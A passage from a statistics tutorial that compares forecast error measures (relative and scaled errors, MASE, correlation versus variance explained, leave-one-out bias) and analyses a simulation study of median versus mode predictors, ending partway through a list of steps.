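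The two methods' RRMSE values, 0.83 and 0.85, are also misleading. Predicting zero coal at every hole would give an RRMSE of 1.00, which is not much higher, yet both methods' predictions have a correlation of about 0.8 with the measurements.

SLI's lower MAE and RMSE look more dependable. The researchers tuned the model to minimize the same leave-one-out MAE reported in the table, which gave it some advantage. But it also had the lower median MAE and RMSE in the 100 random splits, with both small and large training sets. For someone estimating the total volume of coal, errors in meters matter more than percentage errors on thin seams.

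The table also shows that the paper's RRMSE is the root mean square of the relative errors, not the RMSE divided by the mean thickness. Dividing by the mean gives 0.231 for kriging and 0.218 for SLI, so SLI would have had the lower error, but these values are far from the printed ones and below the MARE. The paper calls the measure root mean square relative error (RMSRE), which is clearer than "relative RMSE", the name Hristopulos and colleagues used in 2025.

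### Repairs and their faults

Several measures express error in relative terms but avoid dividing by tiny observations. The table shows four of them for the shop's forecasts. For the last row, we assume the shop sold 6, 4, 7, 5 and 8 units on the five days before the test.

| Measure | A | B | C |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| RRMSE with a cap of 3 units | 0.218 | 0.203 | 0.684 |
| RRMSE with a cap of 4 units | 0.194 | 0.203 | 0.558 |
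| Total absolute error ÷ total observed value | 0.167 | 0.167 | 0.467 |
| Root mean square of log(forecast ÷ observed) | 0.232 | 0.271 | 0.609 |
| MASE | 0.40 | 0.40 | 1.12 |

**Capped relative error.** Proppe and colleagues give a version that divides each error by the observed value or by a fixed number $c$, whichever is larger:

$$\frac{e_i}{\max(|y_i|,\, c)}.$$

This works even when an observation is zero, but the analyst has to choose $c$, and that choice can change the ranking. B beats A with a cap of 3 units and loses with a cap of 4. Once $c$ exceeds every observation, the capped measures are MAE and RMSE divided by a constant. Proppe and colleagues note that relative errors become unreasonably large when an observation is no bigger than its measurement uncertainty. That uncertainty is a sensible cap, provided the analyst sets it before seeing the scores.

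**Total absolute error over total observed value.** This measure, also called weighted MAPE, is

$$\frac{\sum |e_i|}{\sum |y_i|}.$$

For positive data it equals MAE divided by the mean observation. It is undefined only if every observation is zero, and it can be read as a percentage. For the coal it is 15.1% for kriging and 14.3% for SLI. On a single data set it ranks methods exactly as MAE does, so it gives no extra weight to small values. If an analyst pools several series, the largest ones dominate again, as pencils did over pianos.

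**Log of the forecast-to-observed ratio.** Tofallis recommends

$$\ln\frac{x_i}{y_i}.$$

The natural log of the ratio of forecast to observed value is −0.69 when the forecast is half the observed value and +0.69 when it is double, so the two errors are equal once squared. In Tofallis's simulations, where the scatter grew with the size of the values, the squared log ratio was far better than MAPE at selecting the right model. Tofallis also proved that a model fitted by least squares on the log ratio predicts the geometric mean.

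The geometric mean is lower than the ordinary mean whenever the outcome is uncertain. In the earlier lognormal example it equals the median, 1, while the mean is 1.133. A company that added up such forecasts over many products would underestimate its total sales by about 12%. The logarithm requires every forecast and observation to be positive, so this measure can't handle days without sales either.

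**MASE.** Hyndman and Koehler's mean absolute scaled error divides by the typical change in the past data. If the model was fitted to the values $z_1, \dots, z_T$, then

$$\mathrm{MASE} = \frac{\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}|e_i|}{\frac{1}{T-1}\sum_{t=2}^{T}|z_t - z_{t-1}|}.$$

The denominator is the MAE of a naive method that forecasts that each value will equal the previous one. The shop's earlier sales changed by 2, 3, 2 and 3 units, an average of 2.5, so A's MASE is 1 ÷ 2.5, or 0.40. For seasonal data, analysts usually use the value from the same season a year earlier instead.

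Hyndman and Koehler proposed MASE as the standard measure of forecast accuracy. It was the only measure in their comparison that they could use on all three example series. Because MASE uses only differences, it works with zeros and negative values, and moving the zero of a temperature scale does not change it.

MASE has weaknesses too. Its denominator is zero if the past values are all equal, and tiny if they hardly changed, so one such series can dominate an average over many. The denominator also measures one-step errors, while the forecasts may be for much further ahead, so a MASE of 1.5 for forecasts a year ahead doesn't mean that the naive method would have been more accurate a year ahead. Like MAE, MASE favours forecasts of the median, so always forecasting zero can give the best score for a spare part that customers rarely order.

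## What correlation shows and what it misses

Pearson's correlation, R, measures how closely the forecasts and observations follow a straight line, even if that line is not the one where they are equal. In the shop example, forecast A is one unit too high every day but has an R of 1. Forecast B, which is wrong only on the last day, has an R of 0.79. R is undefined for forecast C because a constant forecast has no variation to compare with the sales.

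R is blind to A's mistake because it compares each value only with the average of its own series. Suppose we replace every forecast $x_i$ with $a + b x_i$, where $b$ is positive. The average forecast changes in the same way, so each forecast's departure from the average becomes

$$(a + b x_i) - (a + b\bar x) = b\,(x_i - \bar x).$$

The constant $a$ has dropped out, and the factor $b$ cancels because it multiplies both the top and the bottom of the formula for R. If $b$ is negative, R keeps its size but changes sign. Multiplying A's forecasts by 10 and adding 100 would give forecasts of 130 to 220 for a shop that never sells more than 11 units, and R would still be 1.

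### Splitting squared error into three parts

R does contribute to the mean squared error, along with two things it ignores. Squared error is the squared ME plus the variance of the errors, as shown earlier. Each error's departure from the ME is $(y_i - \bar y) - (x_i - \bar x)$. Squaring and averaging this, with $s_x$ and $s_y$ for the standard deviations of the forecasts and the observations (both dividing by $n$), gives

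$$\mathrm{Var}(e) = s_y^2 + s_x^2 - 2 s_x s_y R = (s_x - s_y)^2 + 2 s_x s_y (1-R).$$

The mean squared error is therefore

$$\mathrm{RMSE}^2 = \mathrm{ME}^2 + (s_x - s_y)^2 + 2 s_x s_y (1 - R).$$

*Breaking the Correlation Plateau* (2026) proves the same formula. It is exact for any set of numbers and needs no assumption about their distribution.

| Forecast | Squared ME | Squared difference in spread | Imperfect correlation | Mean squared error |
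| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| B | 1 | 1.35 | 2.65 | 5 |
| C | 0 | 10 | 0 | 10 |

B's forecasts have a standard deviation of 2, against 3.16 for the sales, which accounts for the 1.35. Stretching the forecasts to a standard deviation of 3.16 would remove the 1.35 but raise the last term from 2.65 to 4.19, so the total error would grow. For a given positive R, squared error is lowest when the forecasts' standard deviation is $R\,s_y$, or 2.5 here, so good forecasts of an uncertain quantity vary less than the quantity itself.

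### Squared correlation and variance explained

Many papers report "R²" as a measure of accuracy, but the name covers two different calculations. One squares the correlation. The other, often called variance explained, compares the mean squared error with the variance of the observations:

$$1 - \frac{\mathrm{RMSE}^2}{s_y^2}.$$

The variance explained equals 1 for perfect forecasts and 0 for forecasts no better than the average of the observations, and it has no lower limit. For the shop, it is 0.9 for A, 0.5 for B and 0 for C. If A's forecasts were four units too high instead of one, its variance explained would fall to −0.6, but its squared correlation would still be 1.

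The three-part split shows how the two calculations are related:

$$1 - \frac{\mathrm{RMSE}^2}{s_y^2} = R^2 - \left(R - \frac{s_x}{s_y}\right)^2 - \left(\frac{\mathrm{ME}}{s_y}\right)^2.$$

For B this is 0.625 − 0.025 − 0.1 = 0.5. Variance explained never exceeds the squared correlation, and equals it only when the forecasts have no bias and the right spread. An ordinary least-squares regression always meets both conditions on the data used to fit it, so textbooks can treat variance explained and squared correlation as one number, but they differ on held-out data.

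Li (2017), in *Assessing the accuracy of predictive models for numerical data*, simulated how much correlation (R) and variance explained can differ. Li made predictions that followed a straight line in the observed values, and varied the slope of the line. Without noise, R was 1 at every slope, but variance explained was −106% when the slope was 0.3 and the intercept was zero, so that each prediction was 30% of the true value. Li then added random noise (standard deviation 2) to each of 30 predictions, using a line through zero in one version and a line through the average of the observations in the other.

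| Slope | R, both versions | Variance explained, line through zero | Variance explained, line through the average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.3 | 0.81 | −112% | 52% |
| 0.6 | 0.93 | 26% | 82% |
| 0.9 | 0.96 | 89% | 93% |
| 1.2 | 0.98 | 75% | 86% |

The two sets of predictions in the first row differ only by a constant, so they have the same R, but one is far worse than the average and the other much better. In the last row, the predictions are less accurate than at a slope of 0.9, but R is at its highest because steeper predictions vary more, so the same noise disturbs their pattern less.

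Li concludes that R and its square are incorrect measures of accuracy and recommends variance explained on held-out data, along with a version that uses absolute errors. The algebra supports the conclusion about R and its square. The recommendation matters in practice, since an earlier survey by Li of 296 published applications found variance explained as low as −153%. But Li overstates the case by calling variance explained a universal tool for comparing models of any variable in any discipline. It ranks models exactly as RMSE does on a single data set, but across data sets it depends on how much the observations vary, so the same errors score better where the observations are more spread out.

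A model can have a respectable R and still, without correction, predict no better than always guessing the average. *Designing for Prediction* (Tipton, 2026) derives formulas for the R and variance explained to expect from leave-one-out cross-validation. Consider a least-squares regression with 10 predictors and 100 observations, none of them unusually influential. If the predictors are just strong enough for the model to match the average, with a variance explained of zero, the expected R is about 0.23. The regression picks up a real pattern but exaggerates it. Ridge regression, which shrinks the coefficients, largely avoids this. With the ideal amount of shrinkage, a model that only matches the average has an expected R of about 0.07.

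### Why held-out R² can be very negative

A strongly negative variance explained (R²) doesn't always mean the model is bad. *Figuring Out Figure 1* (Simmons, 2026) traced one such value to its source. The value came from a psychology paper that reanalyzed 15 laboratories' repetitions of an experiment. Participants imagined that they had either paid for a football ticket or got it free, then rated on a nine-point scale how likely they were to go to the game in freezing weather. The model's only predictor was which group each person was in. Its median R² was 0.051 on the data used to fit it and −0.128 in ten-fold cross-validation. For one laboratory with 113 participants, the cross-validated R² was −0.88.

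Most of that came from a single fold with an R² of −8.077. The 11 people in that fold happened to give almost the same high rating, averaging 8.73. The other 102 people averaged 6.91, so the model's predictions were too low. R² compares the model with a forecast that gives everyone the average of the test values. No forecaster could have known that average, and in this fold it was almost exactly right for everyone. In another fold, a nearly identical model had an R² of 0.019.

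With three larger folds, the same laboratory's figure rose from −0.88 to 0.027, even though each model was trained on fewer people. Calculating R² from all the predictions pooled together, instead of averaging it over the ten folds, raised the median across the 15 laboratories from −0.128 to −0.031. The RMSE and MAE were nearly the same on new data as on the fitted data, so Simmons found no sign of serious overfitting.

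Software packages add to the confusion by calculating different statistics. According to Simmons, the paper's Python package calculates variance explained in each fold and averages the results. The most common R package for cross-validation squares the correlation instead, so the result is never negative, even when predictions fall as the observed values rise.

### How leave-one-out produces a correlation of −1

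Leave-one-out cross-validation can make R strongly negative when there is nothing to predict. Suppose a forecaster has no useful information and predicts each held-out value by the average of the others. With $n$ values, the forecast is

$$x_i = \frac{n\bar y - y_i}{n-1} = \bar y - \frac{y_i - \bar y}{n-1}.$$

This is a straight line in $y_i$ with a negative slope, so R is exactly −1 whenever the data vary. The higher the held-out value, the lower the average of the rest. For the shop's sales of 2, 4, 5, 8 and 11, the forecasts are 7, 6.5, 6.25, 5.5 and 4.75.

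The slope is only $-1/(n-1)$, so with 1,000 values the forecasts are almost constant, but R is still −1 because it doesn't depend on the size of the slope. RMSE hardly changes unless there are few values. It is $n/(n-1)$ times the standard deviation of the data, which is 25% too high with five values and 2% too high with fifty. Larger folds weaken the effect but don't remove it. *Stacked Penalized Logistic Regression for Selecting Views in Multi-View Learning* (2018) proves that with equal folds R is negative unless every fold has the same average.

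Barnston and van den Dool (1993), in *A Degeneracy in Cross-Validated Skill in Regression-Based Forecasts*, found that this problem becomes severe when the predictors are weak, as they often are in climate forecasting. A regression with weak predictors issues forecasts close to the training average, so the small shifts in that average dominate the pattern. By Tipton's formula, the expected R is negative when the predictors explain less than $1/n$ of the variance, or 2% with 50 observations. Barnston and van den Dool suggested leaving out more data each time, treating negative correlations as zero, or using another measure such as RMSE.

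*Distributional bias compromises leave-one-out cross-validation* (Austin, Pe’er and Korem, 2025) measured the effect in machine learning, mostly for models that sort cases into two classes. It scored these models by the area under the ROC curve (AUC), the chance that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. Guessing gives 0.5. On data sets of at least 250 cases with random labels and 20 random inputs, logistic regression averaged 0.23, far worse than guessing. Random forests and a nearest-neighbour method, whose predictions stay less close to the training average, averaged 0.48. A rule that predicted the negative of the training average scored 1, the maximum, although it would be useless on new cases.

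Their remedy drops one more case from each training set, chosen at random from the class opposite to that of the held-out case. Every training set then has the same mix of classes, and logistic regression on random data scored about 0.5. On 49 real data sets, each cut to 50 cases, the median AUC rose from 0.74 to 0.81. In four reanalyses of published medical models, the gains were between 0.005 and 0.021.

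The bias can also affect which model an analyst chooses. It lowers the scores of heavily shrunken models most, because their predictions stay closest to the training average. When Austin and colleagues tuned a model of side effects from cancer immunotherapy, ordinary leave-one-out favored less shrinkage than the rebalanced version did.

For numerical forecasts, the training average usually can't be made to match the overall average exactly. Austin and colleagues drop the value that brings the training average closest to the overall average without passing it, or drop nothing if no value would help. On random data, this raised the median variance explained from −0.016 to −0.009. They treat zero as the correct result, but a model fitted to noise should predict new data slightly worse than the average does, so part of the remaining shortfall may be real. On 19 real data sets, the median was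 0.44 with either method.

In *Recent paper*, a discussion on the forum of the statistical software Stan, one commenter called the bias a long-known issue. The commenter argued that it is smaller for smooth scores calculated case by case, and that two models tested on the same data probably share most of it, so the difference between them is affected even less. They accepted that balancing may help with AUC or classification accuracy, for which analysts have traditionally left out two cases at a time. These comments are consistent with the small changes that Austin and colleagues found for numerical forecasts. R requires more care than variance explained, because it magnifies even a tiny tilt in nearly constant forecasts. The danger is greatest with few data and weak predictors, and it is negligible for the Wyoming coal seams, which have thousands of drill holes and high R.

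### Pooling groups with different averages

R can also make forecasts look much better than they are. Suppose a small shop sells 4, 5 and 6 units on three days, and its forecasts are 6, 5 and 4. The forecasts fall by one unit each day while sales rise by one, so R is −1. At a larger shop, the daily sales and forecasts are all higher by the same number of units. The table shows how pooling the six days changes R.

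| Difference between the shops' averages | Pooled R | Pooled variance explained | RMSE |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | −1 | −3 | 1.63 |
| 2 | 0.20 | −0.60 | 1.63 |
| 5 | 0.81 | 0.61 | 1.63 |
| 10 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 1.63 |
| 100 | 0.9995 | 0.999 | 1.63 |

The errors are the same in every row. Always forecasting each shop's own average would halve the RMSE to 0.82. The pooled R rises only because the forecasts correctly show that one shop is larger than the other, which the owner already knows. Variance explained has the same fault: it is −3 within each shop at every size difference, so the pooled figure is far from the average of the two. *Representable but Unlearned* (2026) attributes this to pooling, which changes both the average and the variance used in the calculation.

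In *Predicting the Citation Count and CiteScore of Journals One Year in Advance*, Croft and Sack (2022) predicted the next year's citation counts for academic journals, which ranged from a handful to more than 800,000. Repeating last year's count gave a variance explained of 0.9935, although the average error was 12.5%. Their best neural network cut the average error to 9.5% but raised variance explained only to 0.9975. Croft and Sack warn that these high values come from the wide, skewed range of citation counts and don't show that every model is excellent.

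Seasons can have the same effect as groups. Forecasts of daily temperature over a year will have a high R if they are warm in summer and cold in winter, even if they don't show which July days will be warmer than others. Calculating R within each group removes this effect, as does first subtracting the group or seasonal average from both the forecasts and the observations.

### Short and smooth test segments

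R varies a lot by chance when the test segment is short, and even more when neighbouring values are similar. In Li's simulation, one set of 30 predictions was just the average plus random noise, so its R should have been near zero, but it was 0.23.

With 51 independent days, the R between two unrelated series has a standard deviation of 0.14. For two unrelated rivers like the one in the earlier example, where consecutive days have a correlation of 0.9, the standard deviation is about 0.4. Both rivers change slowly, so over 51 days each may show only a few broad rises and falls, which can easily line up by chance. These 51 days give about as much information on R as seven or eight independent days.

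Forecasting the whole segment from a single cut makes this worse. The best forecast for the river returns smoothly from today's level to the average. Doubling today's departure from the average stretches the curve but leaves R unchanged, so for a given set of later levels, R depends only on whether the river started above or below its average. Although the forecaster in this example knows the process exactly, R over the 51 days is negative about 30% of the time. This happens, for example, when the river starts high, falls quickly and rises again later in the segment.

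### Forecasts that will be recalibrated

R is useful when someone will correct the forecasts before using them. Among all corrections of the form $a + bx$, the best one brings the RMSE down to

$$s_y\sqrt{1-R^2}.$$

For forecast B, the best straight-line correction multiplies each forecast by 1.25 and subtracts 0.25, which lowers the RMSE from 2.24 to 1.94. R therefore measures how accurate the forecasts could be after this kind of correction, while RMSE measures their accuracy without it.

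An article in the Science and Technology Infusion Climate Bulletin describes a climate model that forecast June sea temperatures in part of the tropical Pacific five months ahead, for each year from 1981 to 2001. Its forecasts were about 2.5 °C too cold, while the actual temperature rarely departs from its average by more than 1.5 °C. The raw forecasts would look worthless if judged by RMSE, but they improved greatly once the researchers removed the bias.

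The correction was estimated from the same short record. Estimated from all 21 years, it was 2.45 °C. When the year being tested and two others chosen at random were held out, it ranged from 2.32 to 2.63 °C. Across nine forecasting models, correcting with held-out estimates gave correlations about three percentage points lower than correcting with all the years. Held-out estimates can change a model's R over time at one place because they vary from year to year, which a constant correction does not. Anyone who reports R as a measure of a forecast's potential should therefore estimate the correction without the test data and also report the RMSE of the corrected forecasts.

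## An experiment in which averaging changed the better predictor

In a 2025 experiment by Hristopulos and colleagues, the mode predicted better than the median on all six measures in the first simulated series, but worse on all six in the average over 500 series. The main reason is the shape of the simulated process, which has two peaks of unequal height.

### Making the series

Each series starts as a Gaussian process, a random series in which any group of values follows a joint bell curve. This hidden, or latent, series has a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1. The correlation between latent values $\tau$ steps apart is

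$$\rho(\tau) = e^{-\tau/60}\left[\cos(\omega\tau) + \frac{\sin(\omega\tau)}{60\,\omega}\right], \qquad \omega = \frac{2\pi}{50}.$$

A pendulum with some friction moves this way when pushed at random. It swings back and forth about once every 50 steps, but the timing of the swings gradually drifts. Consecutive values have a correlation of 0.99. The correlation is −0.66 for values 25 steps apart, which tend to lie on opposite sides of the average, and 0.43 for values a full swing apart.

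The second step turns each latent value $y$ into an observed value

$$x = \left(\sqrt{1+\kappa^2y^2} + \kappa y\right)^{1/\kappa}, \qquad \kappa = 3.$$

As $\kappa$ approaches zero, this formula becomes $e^y$ and produces an ordinary lognormal distribution. A larger $\kappa$ makes very high values rarer. With $\kappa = 3$, latent values of −1, 0, 1 and 3 become 0.55, 1, 1.83 and 2.62. The formula rises fastest when $y$ is near zero, so few observed values are close to 1 and more are on either side.

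The resulting distribution has a small peak at 0.62, a dip at 1 and a peak more than twice as tall at 2.06. About 16% of values fall below 1. These low values pull the mean down to 1.72, below the median of 1.83. The mode, 2.06, is the highest of the three, whereas in the rainfall and lognormal examples it was the lowest.

### Fitting the model and issuing forecasts

Hristopulos and colleagues held out the last 51 of each series' 1,024 values, about one swing, and fitted the model to the other 973 in two stages. First they found the mean, standard deviation and $\kappa$ that made the training values most probable, ignoring their order in time. Then they fixed $\kappa$, used it to transform the data back into latent values, and estimated the other parameters together with the frequency and the damping rate.

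Keeping $\kappa$ fixed matters because a search over all the parameters at once can fail badly. For the first series, such a search returned a $\kappa$ of almost zero, which amounts to a single-peaked lognormal. This model fitted the data less well and gave worse forecasts. Even the two-stage method had limited information, since 1,024 steps contain only about 20 swings. The typical estimate of the latent standard deviation was too low.

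Agou, Pavlides and Hristopulos (2022), in *Spatial Modeling of Precipitation Based on Data-Driven Warping of Gaussian Processes*, used the same general approach to map monthly rainfall on Crete. They transformed the data to follow a bell curve, made predictions on this latent scale and transformed them back. The predictive distribution on the latent scale is also a bell curve, so its center is its mean, median and mode. Transforming back preserves the order of values, so half the probability still lies below the transformed center, which is therefore the median of the final distribution. It is generally no longer the mean or the mode, because the transformation stretches some parts of the scale more than others.

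The median forecast is therefore easy to calculate, but it is not chosen to make the ME zero. On the Crete data, Agou and colleagues compared this method with ordinary Gaussian process regression, which does not transform the data. Over 246 months, the model with transformed data had a lower average MAE and RMSE, but its average ME was −0.53 millimeters, compared with −0.15 millimeters for the ordinary model.

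For the mode predictor, Hristopulos and colleagues found the peaks of the predictive distribution numerically and took the tallest. Suppose the latent forecast has a standard deviation of 0.75, which is about right 25 steps ahead if the model is correct. As the center of the latent forecast rises past about 0.4, the upper peak becomes taller than the lower one, and the mode jumps from 0.64 to 1.70, while the median stays close to 1.40. Near that point, a small error in the estimated parameters can therefore move the mode forecast by more than one unit. The two peaks are equally tall there, but the lower one is much narrower, so only about three in ten outcomes fall around it.

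### The first series

The table gives the errors for the 51 held-out values of the first series.

| Predictor | ME | MAE | MARE | RMSE | RRMSE | R |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Median | 0.2612 | 0.2642 | 0.1296 | 0.3251 | 0.1606 | 0.7471 |
| Mode | 0.1278 | 0.1344 | 0.0651 | 0.1692 | 0.0814 | 0.9006 |

The mode roughly halves every error and raises the correlation from 0.75 to 0.90. An analyst who had only this series would have good reason to choose the mode.

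The median's ME is almost equal to its MAE, so nearly all its errors have the same sign. The two figures imply that the forecasts that were too low missed by a total of 13.4 units over the 51 steps, and those that were too high by only 0.08. The offset was not constant, since the squared ME accounts for 65% of the mean squared error and the rest comes from variation in the errors around their mean.

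Nearly all the mode forecasts were also too low, but they were on average 0.133 higher than the median forecasts. Adding 0.133 to every median forecast would have lowered the median's RMSE from 0.325 to 0.232, about three-fifths of the way to the mode's 0.169. The rest of the gap arose because the mode forecasts followed the rises and falls of the series more closely.

Part of the median's offset probably came from errors in the fitted parameters. For this series, the estimated latent mean was 0.82 instead of 1, the standard deviation 0.79 instead of 1, and $\kappa$ 2.82 instead of 3. These estimates give an overall median of 1.75 instead of the true 1.83. Since forecasts drift toward the overall median as the horizon grows, the distant ones would tend to be about 0.09 too low for this reason alone.

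The series also seems to have stayed near the taller peak during the test. Dividing MAE by MARE gives an average of the observed values, weighted by their relative errors. For the median forecasts this average is 2.04, close to the peak at 2.06. The same calculation over all 500 series gives 1.19, because many of those series fell to low values where the relative errors were large.

### The average over 500 series

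Hristopulos and colleagues calculated the six measures separately for each series and then averaged them. They also recalculated the averages without 31 series for which the fit had produced an unrealistic frequency.

| Predictor | ME | MAE | MARE | RMSE | RRMSE | R |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Median, all 500 | −0.0472 | 0.3254 | 0.2732 | 0.4079 | 0.3987 | 0.6055 |
| Mode, all 500 | −0.1011 | 0.3475 | 0.2954 | 0.4569 | 0.4520 | 0.5628 |
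| Median, without the 31 | −0.0508 | 0.3292 | 0.2785 | 0.4125 | 0.4074 | 0.5936 |
| Mode, without the 31 | −0.1078 | 0.3528 | 0.3023 | 0.4644 | 0.4640 | 0.5483 |

After averaging, the median is better on all six measures, though its advantage is much smaller than the mode's was in the first series. The mode's average MAE is 7% higher than the median's, and its average RMSE is 12% higher. Both predictors did worse on average than in the first series, so that series was easier than most to forecast.

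The model's forecasts were still useful. Always forecasting the true overall median of 1.83 would give an expected MAE of about 0.47, compared with 0.325 for the fitted model's median forecasts.

The average ME of −0.047 is far smaller in size than the 0.261 of the first series, but a typical series could still have had a substantial offset, because offsets of opposite sign cancel when averaged. For example, if a second series had an ME of −0.355, its average with the first would be −0.047, although the forecasts in both series were far off on average.

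The small remaining negative average is what we would expect from the shape of the distribution. The mean of the process is 0.11 below its median and 0.34 below its mode. Always forecasting the overall median would therefore give a long-run ME of −0.11, and always forecasting the mode would give −0.34. The model's averages are closer to zero because its forecasts also use recent data, but they have the same sign and order.

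Choosing a method from one test can also mislead with real data. Žukovič and Hristopulos used measurements of cobalt in Swiss soil to compare kriging with their own method, which borrows its equations from the physics of magnets. Of the metals they tested, cobalt gave kriging its largest advantage in average correlation, more than 20%. But their method had the higher correlation in 13 of the 100 random splits, so an analyst who tried only one of those 13 would have chosen it.

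### Why the ranking reversed

A forecast of the mode predicts the value at the tallest peak. It is very accurate when the outcome falls there, but far off when the outcome falls near the other peak. The median is somewhat less accurate near the tallest peak, but its errors are smaller elsewhere.

When a forecast is so far ahead that recent data no longer help, the predictive distribution is the overall distribution of the process. Its mode, 2.06, is within 0.25 of the outcome 37% of the time, compared with 34% for its median, 1.83. But in the 16% of cases where the outcome is below 1, the mode is off by at least 1.06 and the median by at least 0.83.

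At this distance the mode is the closer forecast whenever the outcome is above 1.95, which happens 42% of the time. Outcomes at neighboring steps are so strongly correlated that they often stay on the same side of 1.95 for many steps in a row. The mode can therefore be clearly more accurate over much of a 51-step test, as it was in the first series, without being the better predictor in general.

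If the predictive distribution is correct, the median has the lowest expected absolute error, as shown earlier, so its advantage on MAE is expected once the average covers enough series. The median has no such guarantee on the other measures, where the result depends on the shape of the distribution. The next table gives the long-run errors from always forecasting the overall mean, median or mode of this process.

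| Constant forecast | MAE | RMSE | MARE | RRMSE |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mean, 1.72 | 0.48 | 0.58 | 0.41 | 0.68 |
| Median, 1.83 | 0.47 | 0.59 | 0.43 | 0.74 |
| Mode, 2.06 | 0.51 | 0.67 | 0.50 | 0.89 |

The median beats the mode in every column. The best constant forecast is 1.83 for MAE, 1.72 for RMSE, 1.48 for MARE and 1.11 for RRMSE. None of these is above the median, and each expected error grows as the forecast rises above its best value. Since the mode is higher than the median, it does worse on all four. Its MAE is 8% higher than the median's and its RMSE is 14% higher, close to the 7% and 12% in the experiment.

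But the mode can have a lower expected MARE than the median when recent data indicate low values. Suppose the latent forecast is centered on 0 with a standard deviation of 0.75. The taller peak is then the one at the lower value, so the mode is 0.58, while the median is 1. The mode's expected MARE is slightly lower, 0.39 against 0.41, because relative error favors low forecasts, but its expected MAE is much higher, 0.54 against 0.41. The median's lower MARE in the experiment is therefore an average over situations, some of which favor the mode.

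Correlation is harder to predict from theory because it depends on how the forecasts move over the whole test segment. The jumps between peaks may have lowered the mode's R, since a jump at the wrong time moves the forecast in the wrong direction. The published averages do not show how often this happened.

Hristopulos and colleagues did not test the mean, although their paper gives an integral for calculating it. If the distribution is correct, the mean has the lowest expected squared error, and in the table of constant forecasts it also beats the median on MARE and RRMSE. The experiment therefore shows that the median is better than the mode for this process, but not that it is the best choice on all six measures. *Spatio‐temporal precipitation climatology over complex terrain using a censored additive regression model* instead matches the forecast to the measure, using the median of each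 rainfall distribution to calculate MAE and its mean to calculate RMSE.

### Long tails and 31 bad fits

The averages hide wide differences between series. RRMSE has a long upper tail, which Hristopulos and colleagues attribute to low values of the process. The average RRMSE therefore partly measures how often a series fell to its lower peak during the test.

The distribution of R has a long lower tail, and R is negative for a few series. Hristopulos and colleagues suspect that the parameter search got stuck in these cases because it used a local method, which can settle on a solution that is better only than those near it. They believe a global search would avoid the problem. That may be true of some series, but R can be negative even when the fit is good. In the earlier river example, R over 51 days was negative about 30% of the time, even though the forecaster knew the process exactly.

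The 31 series with unrealistic frequencies also give little support to the idea that bad fits caused the worst forecasts. Each had an estimated frequency above 1, which means a period of about six steps or fewer instead of 50. If bad fits were the cause, leaving these series out should have improved the averages, but it slightly raised every average error and lowered R. Hristopulos and colleagues call this result somewhat surprising.

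The published averages make it possible to work out how the 31 did on their own. For MAE, multiply the average over all 500 series by 500, subtract 469 times the average without the 31, and divide by 31. For the median this gives

$$\frac{500 \times 0.3254 - 469 \times 0.3292}{31} \approx 0.27.$$

The same calculation for the other measures shows that the two predictors were almost tied in these series.

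| Predictor, the 31 series only | MAE | MARE | RMSE | RRMSE | R |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Median | 0.27 | 0.19 | 0.34 | 0.27 | 0.79 |
| Mode | 0.27 | 0.19 | 0.34 | 0.27 | 0.78 |

Both predictors did better here than in the other 469 series. This may be because some of the frequencies were less wrong than they looked. The data come only at whole-number times, and at those times a cosine with a frequency of 0.126 has the same values as one with a frequency of 0.126 + 2π, or 6.41. A model whose frequency is far from the true one can therefore imply much the same correlations between data points as the true model. The averages cannot confirm this explanation, and with only 31 series, chance may also have played a part.

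A forecast can be good even if a parameter is unrealistic. The median leads with or without these series, so excluding them does not affect the ranking.

### A near-tie on sandstone

Hristopulos and colleagues also compared the two predictors on the permeability of Berea sandstone, or how easily fluid passes through it. The 1,600 measurements average 52.5 millidarcies, with a standard deviation of 15.8. The researchers fitted the model to 500 randomly chosen points and predicted the other 1,100, then did the same with 1,100 training points and 500 test points.

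| Training points | Predictor | ME | MAE | MARE | RMSE | RRMSE | R |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 500 | Median | 0.55 | 6.65 | 0.13 | 8.67 | 0.16 | 0.83 |
| 500 | Mode | 0.62 | 6.66 | 0.12 | 8.68 | 0.16 | 0.83 |
| 1,100 | Median | 0.21 | 5.59 | 0.11 | 7.18 | 0.14 | 0.89 |
| 1,100 | Mode | 0.28 | 5.59 | 0.11 | 7.18 | 0.14 | 0.89 |

The choice of predictor hardly matters here because the two forecasts are nearly the same. The fitted distribution has a single peak and little skew, so the mode forecasts were on average only 0.07 millidarcies below the median forecasts, about 1% of the MAE. Doubling the number of training points had a far larger effect, lowering the MAE by about 1 millidarcy.

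The mode's lower MARE with 500 training points is probably due to rounding. When the researchers repeated the analysis with a more flexible correlation formula, the median's other measures stayed the same but its MARE was 0.12.

The sandstone results also confirm that the ME is calculated from the observed value minus the forecast. Hristopulos and colleagues proved that when $\kappa$ is 1 or less, every peak of the distribution lies below the median. They estimated $\kappa$ at 0.88 for the sandstone, so the mode forecasts must be lower than the median forecasts. The mode forecasts also have the higher ME, which would be impossible if the error were the forecast minus the observed value. The positive MEs in the first simulated series therefore mean that the forecasts were too low on average.

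### How far the result extends

All 500 series came from the same process with the same parameters, which determine which peak is taller. If the latent standard deviation were 1.5 instead of 1, the peak at the lower value would be taller. The mode would then often be below the median instead of above it, and it might do better on the relative measures. With a smaller $\kappa$ and less variation, the distribution can have a single peak, and the two predictors may be almost as close as they were on the sandstone.

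The averages also combine forecasts from one to 51 steps ahead. With the true parameters, the standard deviation of the latent forecast is about 0.2 at five steps and 0.9 at 50. The median and the mode are close together when the predictive distribution is narrow, so most of the difference between the predictors probably comes from the later steps. Someone who needs forecasts only a few steps ahead might see almost no difference.

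The fitted model also used the same transformation and correlation formula as the process that generated the data, so the fit only had to find the right parameters. Real data rarely offer this advantage. The formula may be wrong, and the median is then no longer guaranteed to have a lower expected MAE than the mode. Hristopulos and colleagues did not report how often their 95% prediction intervals contained the outcome across the 500 series, so the published results do not establish how accurate the predictive distributions were, even in this favorable case.

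## Averaging over realizations and testing the difference

The worse predictor can score better on a single series by chance, as it did on the first simulated series of the 2025 experiment. Averaging over many series removes most of this chance variation, but the result depends on how the analyst combines the scores and handles failed fits. Real data usually consist of only one record, so a test on them uses far less information.

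### Running the comparison

For a simulated process, the comparison has five steps:

1. Draw new random numbers and make a complete series.
2. Hold out the test values and fit the model to the rest.
3. Take both predictors' forecasts from that fit.
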